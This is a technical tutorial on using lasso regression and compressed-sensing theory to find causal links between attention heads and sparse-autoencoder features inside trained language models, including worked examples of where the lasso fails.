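# Finding causal links inside trained models with l1-regularised regression

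## What does it mean to find a causal link inside a trained model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts using data. Developers design the training process but not the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and in most cases they do not know what those steps are. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: someone understands a network's mechanisms if what they know about them makes it possible to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

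In much of this work, researchers want to know which of a network's thousands of parts directly affect which others. One method is the lasso, a form of regression that explains an outcome with a few predictors and sets the coefficients of the rest to exactly zero. Researchers can switch parts of the model off in planned combinations and regress the model's score on which parts were off, or they can record the parts' activity while the model runs normally and regress later parts on earlier ones. Both approaches produce a short list of candidate causes.

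### Activations, heads and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every input. Anyone who has the model on their own computer can read the activations exactly and overwrite them during a computation, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain.

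Most language models are transformers, whose layers share a channel that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which starts as a list of numbers representing that token. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any point is the sum of that starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer works on each token separately and consists of individual units called neurons.

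Because the stream is a sum, whatever a head adds in layer 3 is still there in layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it. Any head can therefore affect any later layer directly. A researcher who knows the architecture knows that nearly all forward links are possible, but knows very little about which ones matter.

### From activations to features

Neurons and attention heads are awkward units to study, even though they are the obvious ones. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same problem. A link from one such neuron to another is hard to interpret even when it is real.

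The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes its two halves: an encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original. Training leaves the language model itself untouched and pushes the autoencoder towards a close reconstruction from few items. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

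x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + c + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model. Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input (zero for most directions), c is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum doesn't reproduce. A feature is a direction together with its strength.

The dictionaries are large. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders that expand 768 activations per layer into 32,768 features for GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. One feature in the last layer responds to words ending in "-self". Researchers rarely have to train such dictionaries themselves. For example, Google released a set for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy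 and colleagues, 2025).

A component is any unit in a model that a researcher treats as one variable, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature.

### Direct links, indirect links and shared causes

The basic way to test a component is to change it and observe the effect on the model's output. In an ablation, the researcher switches the component off by replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one saved from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome"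 towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Ablating the same component could disturb the output for many other reasons, for instance if the component also helps to register that the sentence is in English.

Both operations are interventions as philosophers and statisticians use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes without changing how the rest of the system works. This takes one line of code in a network, though it is hard to do outside computing.

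Why intervene at all, when every activation is there to read? Take three components, A, B and C, in successive layers, and suppose that in every recording B is twice A and C is six times A. When A is 1, B is 2 and C is 6. Two different wirings would produce these recordings:

- In a chain, A drives B and B drives C. The model computes B = 2A and then C = 3B.
- With a shared cause, A drives the other two separately. The model computes B = 2A and C = 6A.

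The chain and the shared cause agree on every input, so no number of recordings can distinguish them, but overwriting B can. If we set B to 0 while A stays at 1, C falls to 0 in the chain but stays at 6 under the shared cause.

One component has a direct link to another if changing the first, while holding the other listed components fixed, changes the second. In the chain, B has a direct link to C. A has only an indirect link to C, because changing A doesn't change C when B is held fixed. In the shared-cause case, B and C rise and fall together, but neither has a link to the other.

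Whether a link counts as direct depends on which variables are listed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If B is removed from the list, A in the chain counts as having a direct link to C. So a researcher who lists only attention heads will record some links as direct even though they run through an MLP layer. That is not a mistake, as long as everyone remembers what was on the list.

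Testing one direct link requires a narrower kind of patching, because patching a whole component changes what every later component receives from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) contrasts patching a whole component with patching a single edge, where the new value of A reaches only C and everything else, including B, still gets the old value. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of test path patching. They recommend it because a direct effect and a mediated one can look identical when researchers patch whole components.

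### The same question as a regression

Regression replaces these separate tests with one equation:

y = Xb + error

The list y holds one outcome per measurement. The design matrix X has one row per measurement and one column per component. The unknown b has one coefficient per component, and the aim is to find which coefficients are not zero. Two quite different experiments fit this form.

| | Planned ablations | Recorded activations |
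|---|---|---|
| A row of X | which components the experimenter switched off in one run | the values of the earlier components on one text |
| y | the model's score in that run | the value of one later component on that text |
| b | the change in score from switching off each component | the weight of each earlier component in predicting the later one |
| Error | interactions between components, and chance variation in the score | whatever a linear formula misses, and causes missing from the list |

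*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first kind of experiment on attention heads. Each entry of X is one if a head is off and zero if it is on, and y is the model's accuracy on a task such as school mathematics. A large negative coefficient marks a head whose removal lowers accuracy. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses the same design on a model with 1,152 heads. It applies 200 random masks, each switching off about 5% of the heads, and fits a lasso to the changes in accuracy.

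Yin and colleagues ran the second kind. They recorded features in GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences and regressed each layer's features on those of the layer before. They didn't need statistics to find the direction of a link, because a later layer cannot influence an earlier one. The same text always produces the same activations, so, unusually, y has no random noise. Yin and colleagues instead interpret the error term as the gap between the model's actual nonlinear computation and the best linear approximation of it.

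It matters a great deal whether the model or the experimenter sets X. In the example with A, B and C, regressing C on recorded values of A and B cannot identify the wiring, because C = 3B, C = 6A and C = 3A + 1.5B all fit perfectly in either case. We can distinguish the wirings by fixing the input at A = 1 and running all four combinations of A and B switched on or off. Under the shared cause, least squares correctly gives −6 for switching off A and 0 for switching off B. In the chain, it gives −3 for each.

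The regression on ablations also gives A as large a coefficient as it gives B, although A has no direct link to C in the chain, because switching off A switches off B too. An ablation coefficient measures the total effect of removing a component. When y is the model's score, the regression therefore picks out the heads on which the score depends, directly or indirectly, but does not show how those heads connect to each other. Regression on recorded activations does aim at direct links, since each coefficient describes how y varies with one predictor when the others are equal. However, it adjusts for the other predictors only arithmetically, without holding anything fixed inside the model.

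### What it costs to test links one at a time

Interventions give better evidence than regression, so the reason to use regression is that it needs fewer evaluations. Each evaluation runs the model through a whole set of test questions. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Bair and colleagues studied, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so ablating each head once takes 1,024 evaluations. A more careful search finds the head whose removal does the most damage, keeps it off, and tests the remaining heads again. Bair and colleagues needed 5,120 evaluations to find five heads this way, compared with 100 to 400 for their regressions.

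That covers only links from heads to a score. For links between heads, each of the 496 pairs of layers offers 32 × 32 candidates, which makes 507,904 possible links. For links between features, two dictionaries of 30,000 features each, one for an earlier layer and one for a later layer, allow 900 million pairs. At a hundred tests a second, testing every pair on a single text would take more than three months.

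A researcher can reduce the number of runs by ablating one early feature and measuring the change in all the later ones at once, which cuts 900 million tests to 30,000 runs per text. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports doing this for a model of gene activity in single cells, ablating 4,065 features of one layer in turn and measuring the effect on features in three later layers, using 20 cells. Repeating 30,000 ablations over the 8,551 sentences of Yin and colleagues would still take about 257 million runs. Measuring an ablation's effects several layers later also mixes direct links with indirect ones.

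Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effects from gradients, the slopes that training software already computes. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give the approximate effect of every component on the output at once. Regression on recorded activations needs the model only for the forward pass that collects the data, and the rest is ordinary numerical computing.

### What the regression takes for granted

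With 200 measurements and 1,152 unknown coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data. The regression selects one by assuming that few links exist, so that nearly all the true coefficients are zero or close to it. Bair and colleagues openly state this assumption and a second one, that the effect of removing several heads is about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They treat any departure from the sum as noise. *See What I See, Know What I Think* more cautiously describes the additive formula as a heuristic for ranking heads that does not imply heads act independently.

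Additivity fails in the chain above, where removing A, B, or both causes the same drop of 6. In real models, it also fails in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job, and then take over much of its work. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Ablating either head alone therefore understates what the pair contributes.

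Even where both assumptions hold, correlation between predictors can mislead. Drawing ablation masks at random keeps the columns of X nearly uncorrelated, but recorded features are correlated whenever the things they represent occur together in text. Yin and colleagues found a link from a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature, which they attributed to sentences in which the two happened to occur together.

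The other danger is error-in-variables, meaning error in X as well as in y. It arises when X contains feature strengths. A network's activations can be read exactly, but a feature's strength is an autoencoder's estimate, and the leftover ε shows that the estimate is incomplete. The standard lasso nevertheless treats every entry of X as exact. The problem hardly arises for planned ablations, because the experimenter knows which heads were off.

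## Why can an l1 penalty find a few links from few measurements?

When components outnumber measurements, the perfect fits that ordinary least squares allows disagree badly. Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends*, point out that at least one predictor will have a positive coefficient in one perfect fit and a negative coefficient in another. The lasso gets a short list out of the same data by charging for every coefficient. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

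(1/2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b_N|)

Here n is the number of measurements and N the number of components. The first term is half the mean squared error. The sum of absolute values in the second term is the l1 norm of b, and λ is the penalty strength. Most software also fits an intercept, an unpenalised constant that represents the intact model's score in an ablation experiment. Robert Tibshirani proposed the method for regression in 1996 as the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", according to Breheny's course on high-dimensional data.

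### Why small coefficients become exactly zero

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated. Suppose each one also has mean zero and mean square one. Let z be the least-squares coefficient of one predictor, which in this case is just the average of predictor times outcome. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each coefficient, which is to minimise

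½(b − z)² + λ|b|

Take a positive z. A negative b can't be the best choice, since it fits worse than zero and costs more. For positive b the slope of the expression is b − z + λ, which is zero at b = z − λ. If z is larger than λ, that is the answer. If z is smaller than λ, the slope is positive everywhere to the right of zero, so the cost rises as soon as b leaves zero and the best b is exactly zero. A negative z works the same way in mirror image, and a single formula covers both:

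b = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It removes every coefficient smaller than λ and pulls the rest towards zero by λ.

Ridge regression, an older method, uses the penalty λb² instead of λ|b|. Its solution is z/(1 + 2λ), which is zero only if z is. Moving b from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the l1 penalty but only 0.0001λ to the squared one, so under ridge even a trace of correlation improves the fit by more than a small enough coefficient adds to the penalty. Real data always contain such traces, so ridge keeps every predictor.

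A more direct approach is to charge a flat fee of λ for each non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. This is best subset selection, and it leaves z alone if |z| exceeds √(2λ) and deletes it otherwise. With λ = 0.5 the three methods give:

| Least-squares coefficient | Lasso | Ridge | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

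Best subset selection picks a few links and reports their full strength, but when predictors overlap, no known method solves it quickly in every case. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose 5 heads out of 1,024. A computer can solve the lasso quickly even with thousands of predictors because its objective is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The lasso shrinks its estimates of link strength, but researchers can undo this by rerunning least squares on the predictors it selects.

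With more components than measurements, the columns of X can't all be uncorrelated, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions. A common algorithm still uses soft thresholding, but on one coefficient at a time. It cycles through the coefficients and soft-thresholds each predictor's correlation with whatever the other predictors leave unexplained. When it converges, the absolute correlation with the remaining error is exactly λ for every predictor in the solution and at most λ for every predictor left out. A false link enters the solution when its column happens to correlate too strongly with the remaining error.

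### Two measurements, three unknowns

Most of the explanation for why the remaining nonzero coefficients should be the right ones, when the equations have infinitely many solutions, comes from compressed sensing. This branch of signal processing deals with reconstructing images and other signals from few measurements. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) describes compressed sensing and the lasso as having distinct motivations but shared mathematical foundations. The basic method in compressed sensing, basis pursuit, picks the b with the smallest l1 norm among all those that satisfy Xb = y exactly. This amounts to a lasso for noise-free data, with λ close to zero.

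A tiny case shows it at work. Suppose two measurements of three components give

y₁ = b₁ + 0.8b₃ and y₂ = b₂ + 0.6b₃

and suppose that only the third component does anything, with b₃ = 2. The experimenter sees y₁ = 1.6 and y₂ = 1.2. Any value t for b₃ fits these numbers, with b₁ = 1.6 − 0.8t and b₂ = 1.2 − 0.6t. For t between 0 and 2 the l1 norm is 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls until t reaches 2 and rises after that. Basis pursuit therefore returns (0, 0, 2), which is correct. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (0.8, 0.6, 1), with the effect of one component smeared over all three.

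If the first two components each have a coefficient of 1 and the third has a coefficient of 0, both measurements equal 1. Basis pursuit then returns (0, 0.25, 1.25), which has an l1 norm of 1.5, while the true coefficients have a norm of 2. A better method couldn't tell which answer is correct from these measurements, because both answers fit them perfectly and have two non-zero entries. In this example, two measurements are enough to find one active component but not two.

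### The restricted isometry property

Only one answer with k non-zero entries can fit the data if X never maps a list with between 1 and 2k non-zero entries to zero. If two different answers fit, they would both give the same y, so X would map their difference to zero, and that difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, turned this observation into a measure of how good a design matrix is. Scale the columns of X to a length of about one. Pick any set T of at most k columns, and combine them with any coefficients c. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

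(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖X_T c‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

holds for every such choice, where ‖c‖² is the sum of the squares of c and X_T contains only the chosen columns. If the columns were perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem would make the middle term equal to ‖c‖² and δₖ would be zero. A small δₖ therefore means that any k columns are nearly perpendicular to each other, even though all N together can't be.

The solution with k non-zero entries is unique if δ for sets of 2k columns is below 1. Finding it with an l1 penalty requires a slightly stronger condition. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) proved that basis pursuit recovers every signal with k non-zero entries exactly if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, which holds whenever δ₄ₖ is below one half. For 5 heads out of 1,024, this condition applies to every set of 20 columns.

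There are more than 10⁴¹ such sets, too many to check one by one, but random designs avoid the need to. If c is a fixed list whose squares sum to one, and the entries of X are drawn independently with mean zero and variance 1/n, then each measurement of c is a random number whose square averages 1/n, and the n squares add up to roughly one. The chance that the total is far from one falls exponentially as n grows. The number of sets of columns that could fail has a logarithm of about k log(N/k). (All logarithms here are natural.) Once n exceeds some constant multiple of k log(N/k), the chance of failure for each set is so small that the design probably works for all of them. Candes and colleagues cite proofs of this for entries drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and for entries of plus or minus one.

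The number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the number of active components but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, also argue that no other set of measurements, with any method of reconstruction, could in general do much better. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing*, proved that for signals with a bounded l1 norm, adapting each measurement to the earlier results can at best halve the worst-case error. An experimenter therefore loses little by drawing all the ablation masks in advance, and can then run them in parallel.

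Ablation masks don't quite match the matrices in these theorems, because their entries are zeros and ones, so their mean isn't zero. Fitting an intercept removes the mean. The remaining variation is random and independent, but it is skewed when only 5% of heads are off. In 200 such masks, each head is off only about ten times. Recorded activations match the theorems less well than masks do, because their columns are correlated.

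### Noise in the outcome

Real scores never follow a linear formula exactly. Candes and colleagues therefore relax basis pursuit so that Xb only has to come within a known distance of y, where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If the noise in y is no larger than this distance, and X meets the same condition as before, then

‖estimate − truth‖ ≤ C × (size of the noise)

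where C is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is one fifth. This is about as good as one could ask for. Someone who knew in advance which k components mattered, and ran least squares on those alone, would still make an error of the same order as the noise.

In practice the constant is much lower. Candes and colleagues created ten signals of length 1,024, each with 50 entries of plus or minus one and zeros elsewhere, and took 300 Gaussian measurements of each. Without noise, they recovered all ten exactly. With noise of size 0.19, 0.93 and 3.74, the average errors were 0.25, 1.33 and 4.67, all less than twice the noise. But an error proportional to the noise can still be large. At a noise size of 9.34, the average error was 6.61, hardly better than the 7.07 from guessing zero everywhere.

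The result also covers signals that are only roughly sparse, which matters for networks in which most components have a small effect. The error bound then gains a second term, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries, divided by √k. Candes and colleagues tested this on signals whose entries were all non-zero but fell quickly in size. At the lowest noise level, the error was 0.69, compared with about 0.47 from knowing the 50 largest entries exactly and setting the rest to zero.

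All of these guarantees assume that only y contains error and that the analyst knows X exactly, so they don't cover feature strengths estimated by an autoencoder. Errors in X harm the estimates differently from errors in y, because their effect on the outcome grows with the coefficients.

### Getting the whole set right

An estimate can be close to the truth overall and still show many false links. Three hundred false coefficients of 0.01 each produce a total error of only 0.17 by the measure above, but they would add 300 false links to a circuit diagram. To find the links, we need to identify the support, which is the set of predictors whose true coefficients are not zero.

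Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, worked out how many measurements the lasso needs to recover the support when the outcome is noisy and the entries of X are independent Gaussian numbers. The threshold is

n = 2k log(N − k) + k + 1

With more measurements than this number, the probability of finding exactly the right set of links, with the right signs, tends to one as the problem grows, provided λ is suitable and the true coefficients are large enough. With fewer measurements, the probability tends to zero for any λ.

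The reason for this particular formula is clearest in an earlier version of the work, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006). The lasso shrinks each of the k true coefficients by about λ, so a little of every true predictor stays behind in the leftover error, along with the noise. A false predictor matches this leftover only by chance. Its correlation with the leftover is a Gaussian number with a variance of roughly

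λ²k/(n − k − 1) + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in y. There are N − k false predictors, and the largest of that many Gaussian numbers is typically about √(2 log(N − k)) standard deviations from zero. The lasso keeps all of them out only if even this largest one stays below λ. Leave out the noise term, square both sides and rearrange, and the result is Wainwright's threshold.

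So how many runs would it take to find 5 important heads among 1,024?

- The compressed-sensing expression k log(N/k) is 5 × log(204.8), or about 27.
- The main part of Wainwright's threshold, 2k log(N − k), is 10 × log(1,019), or about 69. The remaining k + 1 brings it to 75.

Neither number can be used to plan how many runs a real experiment needs. The theory multiplies the 27 by an unspecified constant, so it isn't a number of runs. The constants that can be proved are much larger than necessary. With half as many Gaussian measurements as unknowns, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery in *Decoding by Linear Programming* only if at most 0.023% of the entries were non-zero, which for 1,024 unknowns is less than one entry. In their experiments recovery worked up to about 17%, or 174 entries, and they describe their bounds as "overly pessimistic". In the test by Candes and colleagues, 300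 measurements were enough for 50 entries, which is about twice k log(N/k).

Wainwright's formula has a definite constant, but it describes the limit in which N, k and n all become large, and here k is only 5. In the 2006 simulations, with 128, 256 and 512 predictors and 200 trials per point, the success rate rose steeply around the threshold rather than jumping from zero to one, and the rise was steeper for larger problems. The formula also assumes Gaussian predictors and noise that is independent of them. In an ablation experiment, the predictors are zeros and ones, and much of the "noise" comes from interactions between the heads that are off. Nobody knows k beforehand, either. Bair and colleagues cite the k log(N/k) rule only as informal motivation, and their 100 to 400 runs are well above both figures.

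The threshold is more useful for judging when the method stops saving runs. With 1,024 heads, it exceeds 1,024 runs once about 70 heads matter, and ablating each head separately then takes no more runs than the lasso. Wainwright reports that when the active components are a small share of the total, the lasso needs only a constant factor more measurements than the best possible method, even one that searches every subset.

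### The smallest effect that shows up

A true link also has to be strong enough to be found. Soft thresholding removes any coefficient smaller than λ. Wainwright proved more generally that if the shrinkage is larger than a true coefficient, the lasso fails to recover the right signs at least half the time, however many measurements there are. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage, but λ has to stay above the chance correlations of the false predictors, and noise makes those larger.

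Putting the noise term back into the variance above gives a rough lower limit on λ. For 5 active components out of 1,024, the limit is about 0.7σ with 100 measurements, 0.32σ with 200 and 0.20σ with 400. True coefficients need to be somewhat larger than this to allow for error in estimating them.

These figures are for predictors with a variance of one. A column of an ablation mask with 5% ones has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so with 200 masks the effect of removing a head has to be about 1.5σ to be detected. If scores scatter by 2 percentage points around the additive formula, a head worth less than about 3 points will probably go unnoticed. Switching off half the heads in each run would reduce the threshold to about 0.65σ, but σ would be larger, because a model that has lost half its heads hardly works and all the extra interactions count as noise.

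Analysts can set λ lower than this and accept some false links. *See What I See, Know What I Think* uses a λ of 0.0001 with 5% masks. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, this removes only effects below about 0.2 percentage points, while each of the 100 test questions is worth a full point. Such a weak penalty removes very few links, so selection depends mostly on how the coefficients rank.

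## When does correlation make the lasso choose the wrong component?

Wainwright's threshold applies to predictors that are independent of each other. If a false component is correlated with several true ones, the lasso can select it at every penalty strength, even when the data contain no noise.

Suppose an outcome y equals A + B, where A and B are uncorrelated components with mean zero and mean square one. A third component, F, is on the same scale and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of A and B, but does not affect y. This could easily happen in a transformer. A and B could be heads in an early layer, F a neuron that takes input from both, and y a later component that depends on A and B but not on F.

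With enough measurements, ordinary least squares gives the correct coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. The lasso uses correlations. Here, a correlation is the average product of a component and the outcome, which can exceed 1 because y is not scaled. A and B each have a correlation of 1 with y, but F has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. As λ falls from a high value, F enters first, at λ = 1.2, with a coefficient of 1.2 − λ. A and B then each have a correlation of 1 − 0.6 × (1.2 − λ) with the remaining error, and they stay out until λ falls to 0.7, where this correlation equals λ. Below 0.7 the lasso keeps all three, with coefficients of 1 − λ/0.7 for A and B and 5λ/7 for F.

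| λ | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No positive λ gives the right pair. The false coefficient shrinks along with λ but reaches zero only at λ = 0. The lasso includes F because F can replace parts of A and B with a smaller l1 norm. Adding 0.1 of F makes it possible to cut A and B by 0.06 each, which lowers the norm by 0.02. F is not a perfect copy of 0.6A + 0.6B, so the fit gets worse, but this loss grows with the square of the amount of F. When that amount is small enough, the reduction in the penalty is larger than the loss in fit.

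### Deriving the condition

The same reasoning works for any number of components. At the lasso's solution, the absolute correlation with the remaining error is λ for every included predictor and at most λ for every excluded one. Each included predictor's correlation also has the same sign as its coefficient.

Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has found exactly the true components, with the right signs. β is the list of their true coefficients, b is the list of the lasso's estimates, and s is the list of their signs (+1 or −1). C is the table of correlations among the true components, and c is the list of correlations between one false component and each true one.

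1. The remaining error comes only from shrinkage. It is the sum of the true components, each multiplied by its entry in β − b.
2. The true components are all included, so C(β − b) = λs, and the shrinkage is β − b = λC⁻¹s.
3. The false component's correlation with the remaining error is c(β − b), which equals λcC⁻¹s.
4. The false component stays out only if this is at most λ in absolute value. Dividing both sides by λ gives

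|cC⁻¹s| ≤ 1

This is the irrepresentable condition. The list cC⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing the false component on the true ones. We reverse the sign of each coefficient whose true component has a negative effect on y, then add the coefficients up. The condition holds if the total is at most 1 in absolute value for every false component. In the example the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails.

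Zhao and Yu (2006) named the condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. They proved that for a fixed set of predictors, if the total stays below 1 by some margin, the probability of selecting exactly the right predictors tends to one as data accumulate, with a suitable λ. If the total is not below 1, no choice of λ makes that probability tend to one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) independently reached the same condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* and called it neighborhood stability. They let the number of predictors grow with the data and showed that when the total exceeds 1 for some false component, the chance of avoiding all false links goes to zero at the penalties they studied.

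The signs of the true coefficients can determine whether the lasso chooses the wrong component. If y is A − B instead of A + B, F's two correlations cancel and their total is 0. The lasso then returns 1 − λ for A, −(1 − λ) for B and nothing for F, at every λ between 0 and 1. Zhao and Yu ran two similar tests with 1,000 noisy observations and a false predictor whose correlations totalled 4/3. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the false predictor entered first and never left. With −2 and 3, the lasso found the right pair.

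### How often the condition holds

Nobody can check the condition directly on a real model, since it depends on which components are the true causes and on the signs of their effects. But with a single true cause, the condition holds unless a false component is perfectly correlated with it. Zhao and Yu showed that with k true causes, it holds if all correlations are below 1/(2k − 1) by some margin. This limit is already strict for five causes, at 0.11.

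They also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting to see how often the condition held when all the true effects were positive. When one predictor in eight was a true cause, the condition held for every matrix with 8 predictors, 83% of those with 32 and 19.5% of those with 256. When one in four was a true cause, it held for none of the matrices with 256. These matrices have much stronger correlations than a planned experiment would, so the percentages don't apply to ablation masks.

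The source of the correlation also matters. Suppose F is an earlier component that drives both A and B, rather than a neuron that takes input from them, and its correlation with each is still 0.6. A and B are then correlated with each other, at 0.36 if F is their only common source. This lowers the total to 1.2/1.36, or 0.88, so the lasso can find the right pair. If F drives three true causes in this way, the total is 1.8/1.72, or 1.05, and the lasso fails again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the condition always holds if the graph of direct dependencies has no loops, so that there is at most one path between any two variables. This guarantee doesn't apply to transformers, where the residual stream provides many paths between most pairs of components.

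### Why more data does not help

The condition includes only correlations, not λ or the number of measurements. In a planned experiment, columns correlate only by chance, and these correlations shrink as runs are added. With 200 random ablation masks, the correlation between two heads' columns is about 0.07. If five heads matter, the total of a false head's correlations with them is about 0.16 for a typical false head and roughly 0.6 for the worst of the other 1,019, so the condition still holds. Four times as many masks would halve these numbers.

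Correlations between recorded activations come from the model and the text, so more data gives more precise estimates of them but doesn't remove them. If F's correlation with A is 0.6 in the first thousand sentences because of how the model computes F, it will be about 0.6 in the next million.

*The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties* (Zou, 2006) tested this with three true predictors and one false one that violated the condition. Zou used 100 datasets in each of three progressively easier settings, from 60 observations with a noise level of 9 to 300 observations with a noise level of 3. At least one λ gave the right set in 55%, 51% and 53% of the datasets. This is possible because, about half the time, noise pushes the false coefficient in the opposite direction to the lasso's bias, and the two cancel over some range of λ. An analyst can't tell from the data when this has happened.

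### Good prediction with the wrong components

A regression can also predict well with the wrong list of components. In the example, F alone accounts for 72% of the variance in y once we undo the shrinkage. At λ = 0.07, the lasso's formula accounts for 99.5%, yet one of its three links is false.

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the lasso on part of the data and keeping the λ that best predicts the rest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that this can select the wrong set of predictors even when correlation is not a problem. They considered an outcome with one true cause and a growing number of other predictors, unrelated to the outcome or to each other. At the λ that predicts best, the probability of selecting a wrong set tends to one. A larger λ would exclude the false predictors, but it would also shrink the true cause's coefficient more, which makes predictions worse.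 A smaller λ predicts better because the false predictors it lets in have tiny coefficients and do little harm to the predictions.

### False links among independent predictors

The lasso can also go wrong when the predictors are independent and the effects are strong, if there are too many true causes. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,000 independent Gaussian predictors with 1,010 observations and followed the lasso path, the sequence of solutions as λ falls from a high value towards zero. Two hundred of the predictors had a coefficient of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With ordinary least squares, the 200 largest coefficients would almost certainly belong to the 200 true causes.

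Over 100 simulations, the lasso selected an average of only 32 true predictors before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200 true predictors, an average of 15% of its selections were false. Su and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, because the parts of the 200 true effects that it leaves unexplained add up to a lot of extra noise. The problem persists even without noise in y. Best subset selection, which doesn't shrink, avoids it when the effects are strong enough.

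They also proved that when the true causes are a fixed share of all candidates, finding more of them means accepting at least a certain proportion of false ones, whatever the value of λ. This is consistent with Wainwright, whose formula requires about 2,875 observations in this case, and it shows what happens below that threshold. In a sparser test, with 18 strong causes among 1,000 predictors and 250 observations (the formula requires 267), an average of 13.4% of selections were false by the time all 18 had been selected. With only a handful of causes and 1,000 observations, all the true causes were selected before any false ones. So independent ablation masks should give a list free of false causes if a skill depends on five heads, but not if it depends on two hundred.

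### Remedies

Statisticians have proposed several ways to improve on the lasso's selection. Knockoffs limit the share of selected links that are false. Stability selection limits the number of false links, but under assumptions that correlated components tend to violate. The adaptive lasso can find the right set when the ordinary lasso can't, but it gives no error rate for a particular dataset. The elastic net mostly makes the selection more repeatable.

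Zou's **adaptive lasso** runs the regression twice. The second run divides each component's penalty by the size of its first estimate (or a power of it), so components with smaller first estimates get larger penalties. Suppose the first run gives 0.9 for A and B and 0.05 for F. The penalties are then 1.1λ, 1.1λ and 20λ. If the second run keeps only A and B, F's correlation with the remaining error is 0.6 × 2.2λ, or about 1.3λ. F would need 20λ to enter, so it stays out. In the test where the lasso succeeded about half the time, the adaptive lasso's success rate rose from 67% to 91% and then 100%, with the power chosen by cross-validation.

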